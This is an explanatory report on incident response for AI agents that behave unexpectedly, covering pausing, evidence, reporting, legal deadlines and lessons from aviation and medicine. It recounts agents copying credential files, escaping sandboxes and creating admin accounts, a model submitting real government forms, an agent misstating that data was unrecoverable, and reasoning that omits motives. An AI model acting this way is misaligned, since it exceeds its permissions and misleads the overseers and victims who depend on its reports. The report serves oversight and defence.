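Before asking the agent why it made the copy, the engineer should save its context, because her question and its answer will become part of the record. Preferably, she should ask a saved copy of the agent that has no tools.

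An AI system's answer about what it did or why is a lead to check. Replit's agent told a user that his data couldn't be recovered when it could. When a model explains an earlier action, it produces a plausible account from the text in its context, and it may have no access to what led to the action.

Reasoning that the program recorded before the action is better evidence, since no one had yet asked the agent to justify itself, but it can still leave things out. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models test questions along with hints to the answers. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Those models are now old and the task was artificial, but the experiment shows that a motive's absence from the written reasoning is only weak evidence that the agent didn't have it.

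The most useful questions have answers that the engineer can verify. If she asks the agent why it acted, she may get only a plausible story, but if she asks which other servers it wrote to, she can compare its list with the network logs, which may include a server the agent never mentioned.

### The first message

Once the engineer has paused the agent and saved what she can, or sooner if she needs help, she has to tell someone. People who receive an early report tend to repeat its explanation, so a guess can become the company's position by morning. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier AI Incident*, a blog post offered as an early proposal to attract criticism, recommends preserving evidence before a preferred explanation becomes the official account. It also advises responders to separate what they observed from how they interpret it.

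The engineer's message might read:

> 2:20 a.m. I found that the test-repair agent has copied a folder of configuration files containing passwords to a second server. A scheduled job refreshes the copy every hour. I don't know who asked for this or whether anyone has read the copy. I'm about 70% sure it's a misguided backup. I paused the agent at 2:14 and saved its context, the job and the copied files. The job is still active and runs next at 3:00. I will disable it at 2:50 unless someone objects. Please call me if you can change those passwords.

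The operator has told her colleagues what is still happening and when it will happen again, without waiting until she understood it. Her guess about the cause is also useful, as long as nobody mistakes it for a finding.

Hospitals use a similar format called SBAR, in which a nurse gives the situation, the background, an assessment and a recommendation, in that order. Martin Müller and colleagues (2018) reviewed 11 studies of it and found moderate evidence that it improves patient safety, particularly when staff use it on the phone. None of the studies involved AI, and most compared results before and after a hospital introduced the format, so other changes may explain part of the improvement.

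The threshold for reporting should be much lower than the threshold for halting. Suppose a report takes $100 worth of two people's time, and one in ten reports of a real problem prevents a $2 million loss. The expected benefit of reporting a real problem is then $200,000, and the break-even formula for halts gives a threshold of 100 ÷ 200,100, or about 0.05%. On these figures, the engineer should report the copy even if the chance that it is harmful is only 1 in 2,000.

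She also has to report by a route the agent can't interfere with. OpenAI's agents read credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, and many companies give their agents access to the team chat. An agent that can read the chat could learn that staff are about to halt it, and one that can post there could send a false all-clear. A phone call avoids both problems if the numbers are on paper or somewhere else the agents can't reach. The person who answers should repeat the main facts back so the engineer knows they have the message.

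### What aviation learned from near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early after its crew misunderstood a clearance, and it hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

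The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, partly in response. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing anything. In return, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes are excluded. Analysts check the reports for urgent hazards and send alerts about any they find.

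Protection of this kind can greatly increase reporting. In 2001, Denmark made reports of aviation incidents confidential and largely exempt from punishment. Its air traffic control service received 980 reports in the year after the change, compared with 15 in the year before, according to Peter Nørbjerg, who worked there. The number of incidents surely did not rise that much, so controllers must have left nearly all of them unreported before the change.

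There is much less evidence that near-miss reports prevent accidents. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period, and no one has run a trial comparing airlines with and without a reporting system. Individual warnings have clearly led to fixes, such as corrected charts and better runway signs, but no one knows how many crashes those fixes prevented.

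Experiments show why somebody has to label a near miss as one. In 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of a space mission. They rated him about as highly when luck had saved the mission as when nothing had gone wrong, and lower when the mission had failed. In a related experiment, people who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to take the same risk again. An operator who sees an agent reach a forbidden server and do nothing there could likewise conclude that the risk is low.

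#### Can there be too many reports?

At a threshold of one in 2,000, nearly every report would concern something harmless, and the calculation doesn't include the time someone would spend reading them all. Critics of near-miss reporting fear that the important reports would get lost. Carl Macrae argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health services had copied aviation's collection of reports but paid too little attention to investigating them. Collecting many reports doesn't ensure good coverage, either. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients.

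AI companies could have the same trouble. Johnson reports that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of sandbox escapes may have happened during the summer of 2026. If agents also leave odd notes every day, separate reports on them all would overwhelm anybody.

It would be better to keep reporting easy and sort the reports afterwards than to raise the threshold, since early signs like those the May team at OpenAI saw might then go unreported. One person could read every report of a new kind of behavior, only count repeats of a familiar one, and send anything that crossed a security limit straight to whoever is on call. Operators could also use the counts when deciding whether to halt an agent, since they lack figures for harmless runs.

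People who report problems also need a reply, because someone who hears nothing after three reports will probably not write a fourth. California requires the largest AI developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns and to send monthly updates to those who use it. It is too early to know whether employees trust these channels.

### What the US guidance asks, and what victims need

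In the response stage of their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA advise organizations to collect, retain and analyze evidence as well as shut down undesired activity. In the reporting stage, they advise coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. They also recommend setting up a channel beforehand through which outsiders can report an incident. The moderator of the German wiki could have reported the activity through such a channel if he had known whose agents were filling his pages.

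The agencies note that some practices may apply only to more severe incidents, but for now each company judges how severe its own incident was.

As a preventive measure, the agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning machines that are deleted after one task, which gives an agent nowhere to leave notes for the next agent. But deleting the machine also deletes evidence that investigators may need. A company that follows this advice has to send its logs elsewhere as the agent works, and delay the automatic deletion when something looks wrong.

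In December, Parnes argued in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed." That is a little harsh, since one of the guidance's ten practices is devoted to affected parties. Still, the guidance is voluntary, so victims can't make any company follow it.

The incidents of 2026 support the complaint. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed its break-in, so each depended on Anthropic to find out. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another case, which Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and, in May and August, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The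 department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

A useful notice to a victim would include the times of the agent's activity, the network addresses and accounts it used, the data it reached, whether any copies remain, and a person to call. The company can send all of this before it knows why the agent acted. If it waits for an explanation, the victim won't know to change its passwords in the meantime. A brief pause can be reasonable, because a hasty notice could go to the wrong organization or reveal to an attacker that staff are watching, but neither risk would justify a delay of weeks.

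Victims can prepare as well. The cybersecurity training organization SANS suggests checking whether an organization's response plan covers a break-in caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what it would owe its own customers. SANS also asks whether an organization could prove that nobody tampered with its files, or could say only that it had found no sign of tampering. Most organizations probably could not offer proof unless they had kept a protected record to compare the files against.

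### Legal deadlines

Laws in the European Union, California and New York require some AI companies to report serious incidents even if the companies can't yet fully explain them.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | December 2027 for most systems, in practice |
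| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | January 2027 |

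The European deadlines are the latest a provider may report. Under Article 73, it must report as soon as it establishes a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and it may send an incomplete report first. Article 55 is vaguer, but companies that signed the voluntary code of practice that supplements it promise a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

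Under Article 73, a provider must also inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Standard Intelligence's compliance guide, *Incident Response*, interprets this as covering rollbacks and settings changes, unless the system is actively causing harm. The relevant paragraph of Article 73 contains no such exception, but it concerns investigations, and pausing a dangerous system to protect people is hardly an investigation.

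American state laws require less. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that they require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence to keep, so a developer could report on time and have nothing left to investigate. California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It includes a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone might not qualify.

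The federal government may go further. According to Hoefer, the White House's Super Intelligence Force declared in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. But the declaration is not a statute, and it does not define what counts as an incident.

None of the four laws in the table would normally apply to the engineer's employer, which didn't develop the model and isn't using it for a high-risk task, but older laws might. If the copied folder held personal data about people in the EU and someone outside the company could have read it, the General Data Protection Regulation would generally require the company to notify a regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The engineer doesn't have to decide whether that law applies, but the company's lawyers will want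 to know exactly when she first saw the copy, and her 2:20 message may be the only record of the time.

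## Do short rules of thumb help people under pressure?

An engineer woken at two in the morning won't remember all the advice on halting an agent, saving evidence and reporting what she saw, but she might remember three or four short rules. Researchers have tested short routines on pilots and longer checklists on medical teams, with mixed results.

A good rule of thumb is easy to remember, doesn't require the operator to diagnose the problem, and leaves her other options open in case she is wrong. "Pause the agent" meets all three criteria, and she can usually resume the agent later. "Restore the last good version" is a worse rule because she would have to know which version was good, and restoring it might erase the evidence.

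### Starting from what operators can see

Equipment failures started the accident at Three Mile Island, and the President's Commission that investigated it concluded that human errors in the response made it much worse. Part of the problem was that each emergency procedure at the time dealt with a specific event, so operators had to identify the event before they could choose a procedure. *Developing an Emergency Procedures Writers' Guide*, by Ostrom, Hill and colleagues, reports that investigators found it was not always clear which procedure applied and that the procedures gave operators too little help with diagnosis.

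The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then asked plants to rewrite their procedures so that operators could control a disturbance "without first having to diagnose the specific initiating event," in the words of the NRC's *Task HF4*. The new procedures center on a short list of safety functions, the things a plant must keep doing to contain its radioactive material, such as removing heat from the core. If the core is getting too hot, operators can start restoring cooling before they know whether a leak, a pump or a valve caused the problem.

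Ostrom and colleagues helped write such procedures for a test reactor in Idaho. Operators there begin with a single entry procedure, in which they limit the damage, stabilize the reactor and check the most important readings. The procedure then helps them diagnose the problem and directs them to more specific instructions. Most steps have a second column for what to do if the first action doesn't work. The guide's example is a procedure for changing a light bulb, where the second-column instruction for a bulb that won't come out is "Buy new lamp."

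An AI company could choose its own safety functions, for example that an agent stays within the systems its task requires, that staff can stop it, and that its records survive. The engineer could check all of these at 2:10 without having to explain the hourly copy. If the pause button failed, she would find the next step in a second column, which is to cut the agent's network access.

The nuclear approach has less evidence behind it than its influence suggests. Ostrom and colleagues acknowledge that experiments have not proven most of the advice on writing procedures, though the industry regards it as "good practice." Plants also had difficulty writing the new procedures. The NRC began auditing the procedures in 1984 and warned two years later that many plants were not developing them properly. Its inspectors still reported numerous problems in 1989.

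Different accidents can also produce the same symptoms, as *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* noted in an early assessment. The engineer has the same problem, because a backup and a theft can both begin with a copied folder. A rule based on symptoms therefore works best if its first step suits every likely cause. Operators still have to think even with such a rule. Roth and colleagues found that crews using these newer, symptom-based procedures often had to reason beyond them.

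These procedures are also long documents that crews read as they work. The International Atomic Energy Agency wants them to spare operators from relying on memorized responses to complicated events. The nuclear experience therefore supports starting from what people can observe, but it offers little support for memorizing rules.

### A four-step routine for surprised pilots

A routine short enough to memorize has had both good and bad effects in a flight simulator. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, pointed out that airlines' existing decision routines begin with a diagnosis, which a surprised pilot may be unable to make. They designed one that starts earlier, with the initials COOL:

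- *Calm down.* Breathe deeply and loosen the shoulders and hands.
- *Observe.* Say the basic readings aloud, along with anything unusual, before trying to explain them.
- *Outline.* Suggest a cause, or at least describe how the aircraft is misbehaving.
- *Lead.* Choose a plan and carry it out.

The researchers taught this to 12 airline pilots, the COOL group, and compared them with 12 others. They assigned pilots to the groups mostly at random, but intervened four times to keep the groups similar. Both groups heard a short talk about startle and surprise and flew five practice scenarios. The COOL group also had the steps on a note attached to the control column.

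Each pilot then flew alone through four emergencies in a simulated light twin-engine plane. In one, a flap stayed up on one wing, which made the plane roll. In another, cargo slid toward the tail just after the wheels left the ground, and the nose pitched up violently. The other two involved a false stall warning after a bird strike and a speed indicator that gradually read too low. The researchers scored each pilot against a list of sensible actions:

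| Average share of criteria met | COOL group | Comparison group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate flying responses | 54.6% | 77.5% | Yes |
| Identifying the problem | 50.0% | 50.0% | No |
| Later decisions | 59.6% | 34.4% | Yes |

The pilots who used COOL made better decisions without understanding the problem any better. None of the 24 pilots realized that cargo had shifted. In the COOL group, 5 of 11 pilots flew the rest of that circuit higher than instructed, which gave them more room to recover, compared with 1 of 11 in the other group. The COOL group was also more likely to leave extra distance for the landing when the speed readings were wrong. Each of these differences could be due to chance, but the difference in the combined score for decisions probably isn't.

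The COOL group did worse in the first seconds. All 12 pilots in the comparison group stopped the roll caused by the stuck flap before it became excessive, but only 8 in the COOL group did. When the cargo shifted, five of the eight COOL pilots with usable recordings began calling out readings before bringing the nose back down. One took a deep breath and described the rising nose while the plane was stalling. The researchers had told all of them to fly the aircraft first, and all had agreed.

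The experiment may have caused some of this, since these pilots knew that it was about the routine. Landman said in PsyPost's *A mnemonic procedure could improve decision making in pilots* (2020) that people also set the wrong priorities under stress in real emergencies. Some pilots found even four steps too complex, so she recommended making such a routine as simple as possible and training it until it comes naturally.

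A follow-up experiment with 25 airline pilots, described in *Easy as ABC*, tested a shorter routine called Aviate, Breathe, Check, which puts flying the aircraft first. *Training Startle and Surprise Management On The Flight Deck* reports that it had no significant effect on flying, stress or mental effort. An experiment that small could miss a moderate benefit, but it did not repeat the success of COOL, so the case for these routines rests largely on one small study.

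Pilots also have to use the routine. In the COOL experiment, pilots carried out all four steps about 90% of the time. But when Landman, Groen and colleagues (2019) used a video to teach 38 airline pilots a different method, only 18.4% applied it in the simulator (*Pilot Evaluations of a Non-Verbal Startle and Surprise Management Method*). A company that only emails its engineers a card should probably expect a rate closer to 18.4%.

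An operator watching an agent usually has more time than a pilot whose plane is pitching up. Some pilots in the COOL experiment thought the routine would work better at cruising altitude, where there is less time pressure, and much of an operator's work is more like cruising. The exception is an agent that does more damage every minute, as Knight Capital's trading system did. An operator who stops to breathe and describe the situation then could make the same mistake as the pilots.

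### Checklists for known crises

The evidence for written checklists is stronger. *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (Arriaga, Bader, Wong et al., 2013) tested 17 operating-room teams in 106 simulated emergencies. Each team had checklists for half of its scenarios, chosen at random, and worked from memory in the rest. Teams missed 6% of the lifesaving steps with the checklists and 23% without them.

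HealthExec's *OR checklists improve adherence to evidence-based guidelines* adds that the teams included anesthesiologists, nurses and surgical technologists from three Boston-area hospitals, with someone playing the surgeon. The researchers scored 47 steps drawn from medical guidelines. Comparing each team's performance with and without the checklists helps rule out the possibility that better teams happened to get them.

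However, the trial used known crises, including cardiac arrest, massive bleeding and severe allergic reactions. Each clinician rarely sees them, but they are common enough in large hospitals for experts to have agreed on what to do. One scenario involved unexplained low blood pressure, so a team could start from a symptom, though the researchers still knew the right steps in advance. The trial is good evidence for writing runbooks and keeping them within reach, but it didn't test whether a list helps people improvise when no one has worked out the answer.

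Other trials found smaller benefits or none. *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids* reports that access to the aids reduced missed or incorrect steps by 9 percentage points. Among teams that used them, the reduction was 17 points, from 60% to 43%. *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, a randomized trial in primary care, found no detectable effect from checklists except faster sugar treatment in one scenario. Staff struggled with their equipment and used the adrenaline injector incorrectly 76% of the time. A card telling an engineer to pause an agent will likewise do little if she has never used the pause control.

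Someone also has to choose the right checklist. In *A simulation-based pilot study of crisis checklists in the emergency department*, the checklists helped considerably, but in one of the 12 scenarios with a checklist, the reader picked the wrong one and took 161 seconds to switch. Operators with a large collection of runbooks could easily make the same mistake. A single card for any odd behavior would remove that choice, but it would be much less specific.

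### Asking what changed

Software engineers already have rules of thumb for outages. In *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, Allspaw (2015) studied a real outage at the online marketplace Etsy, where he worked, to learn which ones engineers used. They first looked for a recent software change that matched the problem. If they found none, they widened the search to anything they could think of. They chose between possible causes by how closely the symptoms resembled a recent outage or a memorably difficult one. Before changing the live site, they relied more on a colleague's review than on automated tests.

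*Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), a summary of the thesis with the same title, goes through the outage minute by minute. On December 4, 2014, during the holiday shopping season, Etsy's homepage stopped showing customers their personalized feed. Eight engineers worked on the problem in chat channels. At 1:19 p.m., 13 minutes after the first reports, they discussed switching off a slow sidebar, but they did not find the cause until 1:36. The company's blog linked to a shop that had closed. Etsy's software didn't store the resulting error message, so every visit to the homepage triggered a new request for the missing shop.

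The engineers went through five explanations. Most of their actions were meant to limit the damage and stabilize the site, so they were already following something like the nuclear industry's order of work. The relevant change was that a shop had closed, so looking for a recent software change would not have found the cause, and they recovered because they were willing to look elsewhere.

Allspaw reconstructed the engineers' thinking from chat logs, the graphs they had looked at, and interviews. This describes one team's afternoon in detail, but it can't show that their rules worked better than others. Asking what changed is still a sensible start, because a new release is often the cause of an outage and engineers can check it quickly.

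With an AI agent, the question can mislead staff. The agent may behave differently because it read a new web page or a note from another agent, even though nobody changed the software. The behavior may be rare and have appeared by chance. It may also have started before anyone noticed it, so staff look for its cause in the wrong week.

OpenAI's message board is an example of the last problem. According to Willison, a new training run began on May 7, and the next day an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could write files to the shared server. Someone who asked in late May what had changed might reasonably have blamed the new run, but OpenAI found that an agent had already written a file there on April 20. Stopping the new run would not have fixed the underlying weakness, which was that many agents shared a password that let them write to the server.

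For an agent, the operator would do better to ask what it can reach and what it has read, and then look for recent changes. Once she knows what the agent can reach, she also knows what to protect while she looks for the cause.

The habit of matching symptoms to recent events needs similar care. After the summer of 2026, an engineer may assume any strange log entry is a sign of an escape. A team that has just dealt with three harmless notes may dismiss the fourth.

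### A card of six candidate rules

The card below is an original synthesis of the evidence on halting, saving and reporting, and nobody has tested it.

| When | Do this | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is happening now | Stop it the fastest way you can | Some pilots began a calming routine while their plane was still out of control |
| The agent has gone outside its task | Pause it, even if you think you know why | The explanation may be wrong, and a pause is usually easy to undo |
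| You are about to fix, delete or restart something | Copy it first | Repairs can destroy evidence |
| You don't understand it yet | Call someone and say what you saw | A report costs little, and the other person may know more |
| The agent has stopped | Look for what is still running | Scheduled jobs, extra accounts and other agents can outlast it |
| Someone wants to restart it | Get a second person to agree, and list what nobody can explain | The fault you repaired may not be the whole problem |

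Six rules are probably too many to remember under stress, given that some pilots found four steps too complex. An operator could memorize "pause, copy, call" and keep the rest on paper. The rule about ongoing harm comes first because it overrides the others, including the one about copying. When events move more slowly, she can save the evidence starting with whatever would be lost soonest.

The rule includes "even if you think you know why" because a rule to pause only what the operator can't explain would require her to diagnose the behavior, and would fail whenever she had a plausible but wrong explanation. She can usually check whether an agent has used an account or server that its task doesn't require, provided someone has written down what the task requires.

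For a system that people depend on from minute to minute, the card should also say how to switch to the fallback.

### Two decisions at OpenAI

#### The team that saw the notes in May

The rule "call someone" would have made the biggest difference for the team that saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. If the team had reported what it saw, the leaders who handled the July outage could have learned about the board six weeks earlier. Someone might also have asked why agents in supposedly separate sandboxes could write to the same server.

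The pause rule would have been harder to follow in practice. The notes were outside the agents' tasks, so a team following the card literally would have paused at every one, including the earliest, which only requested a file missing from a test. Pausing one agent would have left the board open to all the others, and pausing the whole training run would have interrupted a lot of legitimate work. If staff saw ten harmless notes a week and paused the run for an hour each time, they would lose ten hours of training a week.

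The team had better grounds to pause when it saw the internet access, because an online agent can affect people outside the company. For notes alone, it would have been more sensible to report the first one, save a copy and let the run continue while someone closed the route. The card would therefore need a limit, agreed in advance, on which departures from a task justify pausing training.

#### The on-call staff on June 27

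On June 27, the on-call staff had a ready explanation for the activity they found, because the agents were taking a hacking test. Following the card would still have meant pausing the test, copying the board and calling someone. The interruption would have done little harm, since no customer depended on the test.

A pause on June 27 would also have been well timed. OpenAI's timeline shows that agents added a plug-in to the server late on June 26 but didn't run it until June 29. The pause would have come after they created their administrator accounts but before they used the plug-in to run commands on the server. If the staff had looked for what was still running, they might have found both the accounts and the plug-in.

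It is much less certain that the card would have protected Hugging Face. In July, the agents escaped through a different, previously unknown flaw. Pausing one test also would not have changed what the newer model had already learned while training with access to the board. The restart rule might have helped, because someone would have had to list the agents' messages among the things nobody could explain. But a second person under the same pressure to finish the tests might have approved the restart anyway.

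This exercise illustrates the card but doesn't prove that it works. The rules come partly from the events in question, and anyone who writes rules after an incident can make them fit it. Nobody knows whether OpenAI's staff would have followed these rules on a Saturday, or how many harmless tests the rules would have led them to pause in the same months.

### A trial of the card

A real test would need operators who face new anomalies without knowing the right answer. Several companies could recruit on-call engineers and randomly assign them to two groups. One group would learn the card and practice using it on a set of anomalies. The other would spend the same time practicing on the same anomalies with their company's usual instructions, so that extra practice couldn't explain any improvement in the first group.

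The engineers would work alone, since the card is meant for the first person on the scene, with simulated tools that can do no damage. About a month later, each would face several new anomalies, some harmful and some harmless, written by people who had never seen the card. In one, a fictional company would lose money every minute, to test whether the card slows people down as COOL slowed the pilots. Judges would score the logs without knowing which group each engineer was in.

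Suppose that, in the main scenario, half the engineers with ordinary instructions pause the agent, save the evidence and report it in time, and that the card would raise this to 70%. With the same assumptions as for a trial of drills, the formula gives:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.60 × 0.40) + 0.84 × √(0.50 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.30)]² ÷ (0.70 − 0.50)² ≈ 92.9

The trial would need 93 engineers in each group, or 186 in all, plus some extra to cover dropouts. That is too many for most companies alone but realistic for several together. A third group of the same size could receive the card by email without any practice, since many companies would probably use it that way.

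Researchers could test each surgical team with and without the checklist because they could take it away. Engineers who have read the card would still remember it after it was taken away, so this trial needs separate groups with and without the card.

The companies should agree beforehand on how many needless pauses they would accept for each harmful agent stopped in time. They could base this on the same two costs as the threshold for halting. If the card group pauses more harmful agents but also far more harmless ones, the card may only have made people quicker to press the button. If the group saves more evidence and reports sooner but makes no better decisions about pausing, the companies could keep the card's rules on copying and calling and drop the others.
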